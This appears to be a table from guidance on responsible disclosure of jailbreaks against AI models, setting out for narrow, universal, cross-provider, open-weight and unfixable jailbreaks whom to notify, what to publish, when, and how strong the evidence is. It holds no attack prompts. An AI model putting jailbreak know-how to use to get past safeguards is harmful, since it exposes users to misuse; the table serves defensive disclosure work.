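| Narrow, hosted | The developer | A general description, and the prompt if it gives attackers nothing new | After the fix, or after about 45 to 90 days | Good that one fix reaches all users; weak on the length of the deadline |
| Universal, hosted | The developer and a trusted outside tester | What it unlocked, the dates of the report and fix, and a general description if the idea isn't itself the dangerous part | After tests on reworded versions; at the deadline, only the fact that it remains unfixed | Moderate that variants survive narrow fixes; weak on how much misuse waiting prevents |
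| Shared by many providers | All affected developers at once, through a coordinator if possible | A general description without the prompt | After the most capable models have fixes; at the deadline, only the dates and responses | Good that techniques transfer between some models; weak that coordination speeds up fixes |
| Open-weight | The developer, companies that host the model, and providers of any hosted model it also affects | Enough for operators to test and protect their systems; the full method only if attackers have equally good substitutes | Before the weights come out if possible; otherwise after a short embargo | Good that copies can't be recalled; moderate that substitutes exist; weak on who uses them |
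| No known fix | The developer, and anyone who can limit access or reduce the damage | A warning and protective steps; the method only if it gives attackers little or users need it to defend themselves | The warning as soon as people can act on it; the method when attackers would no longer gain much | Weak, and based mostly on reasoning about who can use the information |
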